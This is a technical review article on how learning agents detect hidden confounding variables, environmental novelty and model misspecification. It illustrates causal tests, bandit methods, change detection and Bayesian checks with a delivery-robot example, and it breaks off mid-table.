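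Suppose floors are polished on 20% of runs in half of a company's buildings and on 80% in the other half. Drivers go fast on every dry run and on half of the polished ones. If we pick two runs from each building and keep the pairs where the first was fast, the first run's slip rate is 0.27 when the second run was also fast and 0.41 when it was slow. The rate is higher in the second case because a slow run suggests a building where the floor is often polished. If the drivers ignored the floor, the second run's speed would not help predict whether the first run slipped.

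In simulations, the test detected hidden causes more often when their effects were stronger and when there were more environments. When there was no hidden cause, the false alarm rate stayed within the intended 5%. A simpler test, which checks whether the same treatment has different outcomes in different environments, produced more false alarms when the environments differed in how outcomes arose.

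Karlsson and Krijthe also used real data on twin births from 51 places in the United States, with simulated treatments and outcomes. The signal was stronger when the hidden causes produced more bias. With one cause left hidden, the test did worse when it had to adjust for four known causes than when it adjusted for two.

The test can fail in several ways:

- **Linked details.** If buildings with slippery flooring tend to hire cautious drivers, the test can raise a false alarm even if no driver reacts to the floor on a particular run.
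- **Too little variation.** If drivers' habits and the frequency of polish are the same in every building, the second run provides no information.
- **Selection.** Keeping only records with a certain result, such as late runs, can create false alarms if the selection differs between buildings.
- **Cancellation.** For some combinations of parameters, the effects of the hidden cause cancel out in the test. In simulations with 1,000 environments, the detection rate fell towards zero near these combinations.
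- **Few environments.** Each round of the test uses one pair of records per environment, so its sample size is the number of environments. Karlsson and Krijthe combined up to 50 rounds with fresh pairs, but found no significant benefit from more.

The test would also miss the careful driver who goes fast only on dry floors. This driver's speed on one run fully reveals the floor's condition, so a second run adds no information, no matter how many buildings there are. This is a failure of faithfulness. A milder form appeared in the simulations, where detection first improved and then got worse as the hidden cause's effects on both treatment and outcome grew.

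*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) introduced a more powerful test. It fits one model of how people choose the treatment and another of how the outcome arises, separately in each environment, and then checks whether the two models' parameters vary together across environments. If they do, either a hidden common cause exists or the assumption of independent details is wrong. The new test outperformed the earlier one in simulations with different numbers of environments and on the twins data. But it needs models of the right form. False alarms rose above 5% when straight-line models were fitted to curved relationships.

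### Comparing watching with acting

An agent that can act has a more direct test. The driver's logs give a slip rate of 0.1 on fast runs. If the robot instead chooses its speed by tossing a coin, its fast runs fall on polished and dry floors equally often, and it finds a slip rate of 0.4. Causal inference writes the two rates as

P(slip | fast) = 0.1 and P(slip | do(fast)) = 0.4,

where "do" marks an intervention. The coin removes any influence of the floor on the choice of speed. If the conditions were otherwise the same, the gap of 0.3 shows that something affects both the driver's choices and the slips. The robot can learn this without a concept of polish.

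Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, turn this comparison into a formal test for medicine. They estimate a treatment's effect from a randomised trial and again from ordinary records, then resample both datasets many times to see how much the difference between the two estimates varies by chance. If zero lies outside the middle 95% of the resampled differences, they conclude that a hidden common cause affects the records. In their linear model, the expected gap equals the hidden factor's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in that factor between treated and untreated people.

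The gap therefore depends on how the people in the logs made their choices. If the driver couldn't see the polish either, the logs would show a slip rate of 0.4, the same as in the robot's own trials, even though the polish would affect slipping just as much. Agreement between the logs and the trials is evidence that the logs are a fair guide to the effects of actions, but not that the model includes every variable that matters.

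If the logs are long, about 20 independent fast runs would make the gap of 0.3 almost three times its standard error. But if the floor keeps its condition from one run to the next with probability 0.9, successive runs provide overlapping information, and the robot needs about 80 fast runs in a row to learn as much. The gap is far harder to detect when the driver reacts only weakly to the floor. If the driver went fast on all dry runs and 90% of polished ones, the slip rate for fast runs in the logs would be 0.384. Even with unlimited logs, the robot would need almost 4,000 independent fast runs to make the resulting gap of 0.016 twice its standard error.

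A gap can also appear because the two sets of runs took place under different conditions. If the driver worked in summer and the robot in winter, when the caretaker polishes more often, their slip rates would differ even if the driver ignored the floor. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026) makes the same point about studies in different places, where a difference may come from a hidden common cause, an effect that varies between places, or both. The robot can reduce the problem by alternating its own runs with the driver's in the same corridor. If trials with randomly chosen speeds cause more slips in one corridor than in another that looks identical, a factor missing from the model probably differs between them.

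### When the agent's inclination is evidence

The same comparison can also improve decisions. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payout rates, like a gambler facing several slot machines. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two machines whose payout rates depend on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. Both also affect which machine the gambler wants to play, though the gambler doesn't know this.

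| Gambler | Lights | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Gambler's inclination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 0.10 | 0.50 | Machine 1 |
| Sober | Blinking | 0.50 | 0.10 | Machine 2 |
| Drunk | Off | 0.40 | 0.20 | Machine 2 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 0.20 | 0.40 | Machine 1 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine. An inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random finds a win rate of 30% on both, the legal minimum. Neither figure differs between the machines, so standard bandit methods do no better than chance. But a gambler who always plays the machine they are not inclined to choose wins 45% of the time, because the inclination carries information about the hidden factors.

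Bareinboim and colleagues propose that an agent inclined towards option x should choose the action a with the highest value of

E(Y_{X=a} | X = x),

the expected payout from doing a for an agent that was about to do x. Records of people who acted freely supply the payout for following an inclination. To learn the payout for going against it, the agent has to stop just before acting, note what it was about to do, and sometimes do something else.

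They tested this with Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best. Regret measures how much an agent loses compared with a player who always makes the best choice. Over 1,000 plays, ordinary Thompson sampling had an average regret of 150, about the same as choosing at random. A version that also used the inclination had a regret of 11, and adding the records of free play reduced it to 0.9, so most of the gain came from using the inclination. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the records supply starting estimates only for choices that follow the inclination, and that the agent must learn the rest by trial.

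In a second test, machine 1 paid more in the records of free play (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 paid slightly more in random trials (0.375 against 0.35). The best policy was again to go against the player's inclination.

An inclination helps only if the hidden factor influences it. The robot's camera can't tell polished floors from dry ones, so an inclination based on its images would carry no information about polish, but the driver's inclination would. If the robot asks the driver for an intended speed before each run, it will find that its fast runs end in a slip 10% of the time when the driver would have gone fast and 70% of the time when the driver would have gone slowly. The driver's intention therefore gives the robot information about polish, even though the robot has no concept of polish. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between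 autonomy and performance, since a system that ignores human input may discard information it can't get elsewhere.

### When experiments are too dangerous

The robot can learn the 70% figure only by driving fast when the driver would have slowed down. Twenty such runs would cause about 14 slips, which may be acceptable with parcels but not with pans of hot soup. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that in medicine, overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. It suggests using data on whether patients took their assigned treatment, which partly reveals the hidden differences between them.

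Even without an experiment, the logs limit what the slip rate could be if the driver always went fast. The driver goes fast on half of all runs and slips on 10% of those. On the other half, going fast might never cause a slip or might always cause one. The slip rate would therefore be between 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55.

Sensitivity analysis narrows such a range by assuming a limit on the hidden cause's strength. Karlsson and Krijthe note that it can always be done, whereas a test for a hidden cause needs suitable data. But if the assumed limit is too low, the range can exclude the true value. Suppose the robot's designers assumed that fast driving would be at most three times as risky on the runs where the driver slowed down as on the other runs. They would put the overall slip rate at no more than 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. The true rate is 0.4, because polish makes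 a slip seven times as likely.

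## How well do agents detect that their environment has changed?

An agent can also check its model without running an experiment. It predicts its next observation, compares the prediction with what it actually observes, and raises an alarm when the gap is too large. Researchers call this gap surprise and mostly use it to look for novelties, which are lasting changes in the environment that the agent's training did not include.

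In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) had the world models of trained DreamerV3 agents predict the next 16 steps while the agents acted. When they increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure, it dropped to its knees, and the prediction error rose with each fall. When they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick in mid-flight, the error peaked, then returned to its usual level as the quadcopter regained its balance. Some other changes were indistinguishable from noise when they averaged the error over all the measurements, although individual measurements often changed noticeably.

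### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the corridor has always been dry, so the delivery robot has learned a slip rate of 0.1. If every slip set off an alarm, one run in ten would produce a false alarm. The robot can do better by keeping a running total that rises by 0.7 after a slip and falls by 0.3 after a clean run, but never drops below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 2. This is a form of CUSUM (cumulative sum), a test that E. S. Page introduced in 1954. On the dry floor, it gives a false alarm about once in 700 runs. If the caretaker starts to polish the floor and the slip rate jumps to 0.7, the alarm goes off after about five runs on average.

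But if the slip rate only doubles to 0.2, the alarm takes about 80 runs to go off. The robot could notice this change sooner by subtracting less after each clean run, but it would then need a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare, and it would be slower to notice the polish. Whoever chooses the subtraction and the threshold therefore has to guess how large the change will be.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object to tuned thresholds because tuning assumes knowledge of novelties that, by definition, nobody anticipated. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, found that a threshold's effect can change. They set one for a vision system in a Minecraft-like game using novelties they knew about, then applied it to new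 ones from an outside team. The system caught 14 percentage points more of the changed episodes, but its false alarm rate on unchanged episodes also rose by ten points.

### A threshold from the model's own predictions

Zollicoffer and colleagues replace the tuned threshold with a comparison between several predictions of the same world model. They worked mainly with DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. At each step this model has a summary of the past, h, and the current image, x. From these it forms z, a compact description of the present situation. The method has four steps:

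1. The model gives its probabilities for z four times: from the history and the image, from the history alone, from the image alone, and from neither. An empty history, h₀, stands in where the history is left out.
2. The detector measures how far each of the three poorer predictions is from the full one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), which is zero when the two predictions agree and never negative.
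3. The divergence between the full prediction and the one from history alone is the surprise. It is large when the image shows something that the past gave no reason to expect.
4. The detector reports a novelty unless

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)].

The right-hand side is the limit on surprise. It measures how much closer a prediction from the image alone is to the full prediction than a prediction made with no information. In familiar surroundings, the history already predicts most of what the image shows, so the surprise stays below this limit.

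For example, suppose the robot's z has only two values, "corridor clear" and "door closed", and one day it meets a closed door that someone has just installed. The probabilities that the corridor is clear might be:

| Information used | Usual run | New door |
|---|---|---|
| History and image | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| History only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Image only | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The alarm sounds when surprise exceeds the limit. This happens at the new door, where the surprise is 1.99 and the limit is 0.48, but not on the usual run, where the surprise is 0.07 and the limit is 0.61.

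The inequality also fails when the limit is negative. This happens when the image misleads the model so much that the prediction from the image alone is further from the full prediction than a prediction from nothing would be. Surprise can't be negative, so the alarm then always sounds.

Zollicoffer and colleagues present the inequality as a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee. KL divergence is not a true distance, and the inequality can fail even when there is no novelty. Their theoretical argument also assumes that the model can match the true process, which a model with a missing variable generally can't do.

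### False alarms and delays

The tests compared the method with the Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network (RIQN), which Danesh and Fern (2021) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. RIQN has a memory and predicts a range of values for each observed quantity from that quantity's past values. It then applies CUSUM to the prediction errors, which requires tuning two numbers. The test environments were MiniGrid (small grid puzzles), four Atari games and DeepMind Control (simulated bodies that balance, stand, walk or run). Each agent first learned its task in the ordinary environment and was then placed in an altered version without further training.

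In unchanged environments, the new method gave false alarms at most 1% of the time. RIQN's false alarm rate was 52% in the MiniGrid puzzle and averaged 31% in Atari and 28% in DeepMind Control, even though the researchers had adjusted its settings for each environment. The table shows the average delay, in steps, for some of the changes.

| Change | New method | RIQN |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars turn black | 0.01 or less | 2.6 |
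| Boxing: the two players swap places | 0.01 or less | 509 |
| Seaquest: gravity gradually strengthens | 46 | 157 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 53 | 348 |
| Cart and pole: much stiffer joints | 25 | 1.7 |
| Four-legged runner: much stiffer joints | 113 | 103 |

The new method detected all 12 Atari changes sooner than RIQN, and each method was faster on 12 of the 24 DeepMind Control changes. RIQN's speed is less impressive than it looks because it often raises false alarms, and some of these will happen to come soon after a change. RIQN was also not the strongest detector available for comparison. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) describes a later detector, PEDM, that matched RIQN on Danesh and Fern's tests and clearly beat it on newer ones. PEDM uses several dynamics models to predict the next state from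 the current state and action.

The new method was quickest when a single image revealed the change, and often much slower when the change affected how things move. For the stiffer runner, its scores barely separated altered steps from ordinary ones. This fits its stated aim, which is to detect novelties that show in a single observation, given what came before. In the corridor, no single observation is novel, because the robot sometimes slips even when the floor is dry and only slips more often after the caretaker starts polishing. The method does not aim to detect a factor that shows only in such frequencies.

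An alarm can also result from gaps in the agent's exploration. One MiniGrid agent had trained only on crossing the room from left to right, so it had rarely seen the door from the other side. When the researchers disabled the goal, the detector flagged views of the door that had been possible before the change, and its accuracy was 0.49. Accuracy rose to 0.91 with an agent that had trained from both sides of the room.

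### Changes that show only over time

When evidence of a change builds gradually, a detector has to add up surprise over many steps. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, found one-step surprise too weak and noisy to be reliable and instead applied CUSUM to DreamerV3's prediction error. The error also drifts while an agent is still learning, so Yang compared each value with the average of the previous 100. After gravity doubled for a simulated walker, the alarm sounded within 200 to 1,000 frames in all three runs, with no false alarms before the change. However, the moving average also adapts to slow changes in the environment, so the alarm might never sound if the corridor floor gradually became slippery as it wore down.

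The widest recent comparison is *OOD-RL-Bench* by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), which tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon lander. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random moment after the fault as more abnormal than a random moment from the same stretch of a fault-free flight, so 0.5 is chance. For noisy, missing or scrambled sensor readings, the best detector scored at least 0.998. The hardest fault to detect changed how the lander moved, but only when it fired its main engine. The best detector for this fault, PEDM, scored 0.636 and never raised an alarm in the 334 steps left in each flight. Polish would be a fault of this kind if it affected the robot only when it drove fast.

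PEDM's failure to raise alarms came partly from its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score it had produced on fault-free data. PEDM had the best average score of the eight detectors (0.874) but also the longest average delay (272 steps). Adding up errors was not enough by itself to detect changes reliably, since the CUSUM detector in this comparison averaged 0.495, no better than chance. This suggests that Yang's result depended heavily on the quality of the underlying predictions.

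### Broken rules and familiar plans

Some agents model their world with explicit rules and treat a broken rule as a sign of change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes WorldCloner, an agent that learns rules such as "a key opens a door". In a deterministic world, a single violation is enough to raise an alarm. But in the corridor, the rule "fast runs don't slip" fails one time in ten even on a dry floor. A detector that waited for two violations in a row would raise a false alarm about once in 110 runs and would detect the polish after three or four runs.

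Rules make an alarm easier to interpret because they show which expectation failed, but they don't give the agent new concepts. When an observation conflicts with a rule, WorldCloner splits the rule along a feature it already records. It couldn't split "fast runs don't slip" into polished and dry cases unless it already recorded that difference.

Balloch's test environments also include changes that an agent can't notice until it runs into them. In one, deadly lava becomes safe to walk on, which opens a shortcut that DreamerV2 never found. An agent that has learned to avoid lava never sees its predictions about lava fail, so it gets no sign that the lava has changed.

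In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) use novelty scores before the agent acts. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same data as the world model, so it reconstructs unfamiliar states badly. When the planner considers a sequence of actions, it adds up the reconstruction errors of the predicted states and penalizes the sequence in proportion to the total. This keeps the plans where the model has data.

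In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this method reduced the average distance from the goal arrangement from 9.2 to 5.4 for cloth, from 1.39 to 1.01 for rope and from 0.39 to 0.36 for small particles. These figures come from only five scenes per task and the best of four weights. With a slightly higher weight, the cloth result was 8.2. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against states the agent hasn't seen. It would make no difference in the corridor, because a polished floor looks exactly like a dry one and so counts as familiar.

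*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise in a third way, as a reason for the agent to reject input when its sensors may be faulty. This makes the agent more stable when a sensor is at fault, but it may also lead the agent to discard evidence that the world has changed.

### SAIL-ON and its concealed changes

Researchers who test their own detector usually know which changes are coming. The US defence research agency DARPA tried to remove this advantage in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Each trial began with ordinary tasks and switched at some point to altered ones. Independent evaluators kept the changes secret from the teams that built the agents. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the switch.

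*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly-playing agent that keeps a list of expected values, such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, and watches for departures from them. Each trial consisted of 100 games, with one change that took effect in one game and remained for the rest. The agent detected 75% to 90% of changes to attributes such as rents or mortgage rates, 40% to 48% of new classes of objects or actions, and 32% to 52% of changes that rearranged the board or introduced new colour groups.

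The best competing team scored no higher in any category. A changed rent is a new value for a variable the agent already tracks, whereas a new class of object is closer to a missing variable, so the lower detection rates are more relevant here. A higher detection rate also did not always come with more wins. The agent noticed only 32% of the hardest changes to the board but won 82% of the games with those changes, more than the 76% it won without any change. It noticed 48% of the hardest new classes and won 29% of the games with them.

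Goel and colleagues tested agents on a larger set of concealed changes, in a game where the agent has to craft a pogo stick. Their basic agent, which reasons with explicit symbols, detected the change in 83% of trials, with false alarms in 3%. The detection rate was 96% for new spatial relations and 61% for changes in what other characters do. In one variant, a rival became willing to trade but behaved as usual unless the agent approached it. A component they had built to monitor other characters never detected this change.

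### People in the same kind of test

A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) created an example of each level in a version of Angry Birds and tested 47 people and several programs. The table gives the share of trials in which people and Datalab, the program with the best overall detection rate, correctly detected the change.

| Level | Example | People | Datalab |
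|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Actions | A familiar updraught gets stronger | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the other side | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Environments | Gravity points upwards | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Goals | The updraught now pushes down | 0.92 | 0.43 |
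| Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies | 0.97 | 0.46 |

Across all levels, people detected 96% of the changes, usually on the first altered task (1.07 tasks on average). The comparison with the programs favours people in two ways. People could use everything on the screen, while the programs' detectors tracked only changes in how often the program passed a task. People also played one to four ordinary tasks before the change, while the programs played up to 40, which gave the programs more chances to raise false alarms. The programs were simple baselines from 2023 or earlier, so the gap is weak evidence about current AI systems.

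People had more trouble noticing changes, such as the stronger updraught, that they couldn't see until they interacted with something. The version of the updraught change that people missed most often required them to adjust their aim only slightly, and those who missed it did as well as those who noticed it.

### What an alarm establishes

An alarm shows that the agent's predictions have become worse than usual, but not that the change matters. Zollicoffer and colleagues' detector responded immediately when the cars in Freeway turned black, although a car's colour doesn't affect where it goes. Goel and colleagues call this kind of change a nuisance novelty, meaning that knowing about it doesn't help the agent reach its goal with a shorter plan.

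An alarm also doesn't show whether the change will last, which affects what the agent should learn from it. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, halved the strength of a simulated walker's motors. When the loss was permanent, an agent that learned only from recent data earned an average return of 323, compared with 177 for one that also kept its older data. When the motors alternated between full and half strength, the agent using only recent data earned 290, and the one that kept all its data earned 481. A floor that is polished from time to time resembles the alternating case, and a robot that discarded its old data after every alarm would keep relearning the same two conditions. The agent needs a separate diagnosis to tell a recurring hidden condition from a changed law or from noise.

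Most importantly, a missing variable that was active from the start causes no change to detect. In the original corridor, the slip rate of 0.4 that the robot expects already includes the effect of polish. Suppose the robot keeps a running total as before, now adding 0.4 for a slip and subtracting 0.6 for a clean run. The total rises by 0.1 per run on average while the floor is polished and falls by 0.5 per run while it is dry. A long polished spell could therefore set off an alarm if the threshold were low. But such spells also occurred in the runs the designers used to set the threshold, so the designers would have treated those alarms as false and raised the threshold until such alarms were rare.

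## When predictions fail, how can an agent tell a missing variable from noise or a changed law?

In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's law of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the law was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated the planet's position. Johann Galle searched there in September 1846 and found Neptune within one degree of the calculated position.

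In 1859 Le Verrier reasoned in the same way about Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law predicts (by 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree). He proposed that another unseen body near the Sun was the cause, and soon named it Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it. When it failed to appear on the dates he predicted, he revised his calculation of its orbit. Vulcan does not exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the whole discrepancy with a different law of gravity.

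An agent whose predictions fail faces the same choice between an unseen cause and a wrong law, but it also has to consider that the failures may be random.

### Why a fixed law can seem to drift

Let u stand for the missing variable. When the agent takes action a in state s, what it sees is an average over the values of u:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ P(u | s, a) P(s′ | s, a, u).

The last factor is the true law, which stays fixed. The weights P(u | s, a) are how often each value of u occurs when the agent takes that action in that state, and they depend on the surroundings and on the agent's own habits. In the corridor, if a share q of the robot's fast runs fall on polished floor, its slip rate is

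0.7q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.6q.

With q = 0.5, the slip rate is 0.4, as before. If the caretaker polishes more often in winter and q rises to 0.8, the slip rate rises to 0.58, even though the polish is no more slippery.

The robot's own behaviour can also change q. Suppose it starts to drive slowly for five runs after every slip. Most slips happen on polished floor, so the robot now drives slowly through much of each polished spell. Only 31% of its fast runs now fall on polish, and the slip rate across all fast runs drops from 0.4 to 0.28. To a robot with no concept of polish, fast driving seems to have become safer. It can test this by no longer slowing down after slips. If the slip rate returns to 0.4, the robot's own behaviour caused the change.

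The formula also shows why the explanations are hard to tell apart. If q stays the same and the past does not help to predict the floor's condition, the slips look like noise. If q changes once and stays at its new value, the law seems to have changed. The robot has a better chance of recognising a missing variable when the floor's condition changes back and forth.

### A causal graph that switches

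Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, argue that causal relations often seem to drift because an agent sees a fixed mechanism through a narrow window. In their example, pushing a door opens it if it is unlocked and does nothing if it is locked. They represent this with a meta-causal graph, which consists of several ordinary causal graphs, one for each "meta state" (here, locked and unlocked), and a rule that assigns every observed state to a meta state. Their agent learns the graphs and the rule together by repeating five steps:

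1. Encode the present state as a list of numbers and match it to the nearest of several learned prototypes, each of which stands for a meta state.
2. Estimate the probability of each possible arrow in the causal graph for that meta state.
3. Choose the intervention with the highest curiosity reward, which is the total entropy of those probabilities. An arrow with a probability of 0.5 adds the most, and an arrow the agent is sure about adds nothing.
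4. Carry out the intervention and check whether taking it into account makes the other variables' next values easier to predict. Raise the probability of an arrow if it does and lower it if it doesn't.
5. Train the model to predict each variable from its causes, with a penalty for every arrow.

The penalty on arrows discourages the agent from merging different meta states. Zhao and colleagues assume that a graph fitted to data from several meta states contains every arrow that exists in any of them, so using one graph for both locked and unlocked doors adds arrows and increases the penalty. Under this assumption, they proved that the agent finds the correct division into meta states, although it may label them differently. The agent must start with at least as many prototypes as there are meta states.

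Chemical is a simulated environment where the objects' states determine which objects affect which. With noise added to two objects, the new method predicted unfamiliar states with 63% accuracy in one version of the task and 52% in another. The best earlier method, which also learns several graphs, scored 58% and 51%, and a method with a single fixed graph scored 36% and 35%. Allowing several graphs clearly improved accuracy, but the new method's lead over the best earlier one is small compared with the variation between runs. In a robot arm task with magnets, the new method earned an average reward of 3.19, against 2.85 for the next best.

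This method would not find the polish, because it infers the meta state from what the agent observes, and the robot observes the same corridor whether or not the floor is polished. Meta states must also, by definition, differ in which arrows exist, whereas polish changes only how strongly speed affects slipping. Zhao and colleagues also mention that some states are unreachable by any sequence of interventions. The method is best suited to an agent that can already see the relevant variable but hasn't learned what it does.

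### When several models make the same mistake

A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several copies, called an ensemble, from different starting points or on different samples of data. Where the copies disagree, the model probably lacks knowledge. But if all the copies lack the same variable, the omission itself won't make them disagree. Suppose ten delivery robots each learn a slip rate from their own 10,000 fast runs. Nearly all their estimates will lie between 0.38 and 0.42, but each estimate will be wrong by about 0.3 on every run.

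Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found the same problem in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three models to predict what the robot's camera would show next, then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position grew to 2.79 times its usual size and surprise doubled, but disagreement between the models fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm based on disagreement flagged 2% of the runs on the slippery floor, compared with 5% when nothing had changed. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

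The models received three video frames at a time, so their input showed the block sliding. But when Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion, the prediction error changed by at most a few percent. Friction was the same in all the training data, so training never required the models to infer it from the block's motion. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because none of its members would represent the difference in friction. Their ensemble had only three members, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the original model, but the fully trained original also made little use of motion.

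Disagreement between networks can still be useful. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) uses it to detect misspecified models in science. This makes sense when real data differ from the training data, because the networks have to extrapolate and may do so differently. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement ranked a model's errors fairly well on data similar to its usual task (a rank correlation of 0.678), but had no clear relationship to them on data from more random conditions (0.027). A polished floor looks like familiar data, so the networks may agree on a wrong prediction.

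Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, divides uncertainty into three kinds: noise, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only a different kind of data would remove. In one experiment, the answer to a question depended on a hidden coin toss that had no effect on the training data. As eight networks trained, they came to agree on the same hedged answer. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, but the true uncertainty about the coin stayed at 0.368.

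### Growing confident in the wrong hypothesis

Bayesian updating has a similar weakness. When none of an agent's hypotheses is true, its beliefs generally settle on the one closest to the true process in KL divergence. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that more data generally does not solve this problem.

For example, suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, that every fast run has a slip probability of 0.3 or that every fast run has a slip probability of 0.6. It starts with even odds. If 40 of its first 100 fast runs end in a slip, the odds in favour of 0.3 become

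(0.3 / 0.6)⁴⁰ × (0.7 / 0.4)⁶⁰ ≈ 350 to 1.

The robot is now almost certain of a hypothesis that is wrong on every run and does not even give the right average.

A robot that considers every constant rate will find the right average but overstate its precision. After 1,000 fast runs, its 95% range is roughly 0.37 to 0.43, which assumes that the runs are independent. Because polish comes in spells, the 1,000 runs carry only as much information about the average as 250 independent runs would, so the range should be twice as wide. Ranges that assume independence would contain the true average only about 67% of the time.

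Jewson describes a partial remedy, the tempered posterior, which gives each observation less weight by raising its likelihood to a power below 1. A power of 1/4 would correct the robot's range, but its model would still have only one slip rate.

An agent's actions make the cause of a failed prediction harder to identify, because they affect which data it sees and therefore which hypothesis fits best. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) describes a monopolist who doesn't realise that a sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely. In some markets, if she always charges the low price, she infers from her data that the high price would earn more, and if she always charges the high price, she infers that the low price would. In the long run, she uses both prices.

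The robot can fall into a similar cycle. Suppose it always drives fast unless it believes the slip rate is above one third, in which case it drives slowly for five runs after each slip. When it always drives fast, it records a slip rate of 0.40, so it starts slowing down after slips. The recorded rate then drops to 0.28, and the robot goes back to always driving fast.

### Checking the model against simulated records

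An agent usually looks for such errors with a posterior predictive check. It draws a parameter value from its current beliefs, uses it to simulate a record as long as the real one, and repeats this many times. If the real record differs from nearly all the simulated ones in some respect, the model does not capture that aspect of the data.

The result depends on what the agent compares. Comparing the number of slips doesn't test the model, because the robot fitted its slip rate to that number. *Posterior predictive checking* suggests a better measure for a shooter with long streaks of hits and misses, the number of times the outcome switches. If the robot's slip rate were a constant 0.4, 100 fast runs should include about 47 switches between slips and clean runs. Because the floor changes, they include about 33. Only about one in a hundred records simulated from the robot's model would have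 so few switches, so the robot has good reason to reject the model.

However, failing the check does not identify the cause. Suppose the slip rate was 0.1 for the first 50 runs and then rose permanently to 0.7. The robot would again record about 40 slips and 30 switches, so a changed law would also make the check fail. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a check can also fail because the agent estimated its parameters badly.

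Passing a check is weak evidence too. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) finds no general rule for choosing checks and recommends checks that are likely to fail if the model would be misleading on the questions that matter most. According to *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022), checks also tend to be too lenient because they fit and test the model on the same data. The paper proposes fitting the model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest.

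### Mistaking noise for something to learn

An agent can also make the opposite error and keep looking for a cause where there is only noise. Some agents explore by seeking out situations they predict badly. Such an agent may spend all its time in front of a television showing static, since it can never predict the next image. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

Suppose a second corridor has a loose tile that makes the robot slip on 40% of fast runs, at random. The robot's prediction error is the same in both corridors, so a robot rewarded for errors would keep returning to both. Rewarding it for reducing errors would work better, because remembering the last two runs removes about a tenth of the squared error in the corridor with the polish but doesn't help in the one with the loose tile. But a robot whose model has no memory can't reduce its error in either corridor, so it will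 give up on both.

The curiosity reward that Zhao and colleagues use avoids the trap in another way, because it depends on uncertainty about causes rather than outcomes. Once the agent is sure that speed affects slipping, it gets no more reward for testing this, even if the slips remain unpredictable. So the robot would stop investigating the polish as well.

### Tests that separate the explanations

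The table compares three explanations of the robot's slips. Under the first, every fast run has a slip probability of 0.4. Under the second, polish comes and goes as before. Under the third, the slip rate has risen permanently from 0.1 to 0.7.

| Test | Noise | Missing variable | Changed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run many times | Slips occur at a steady rate, with no pattern | Slips come in spells | The rate jumps once and stays at the new level |
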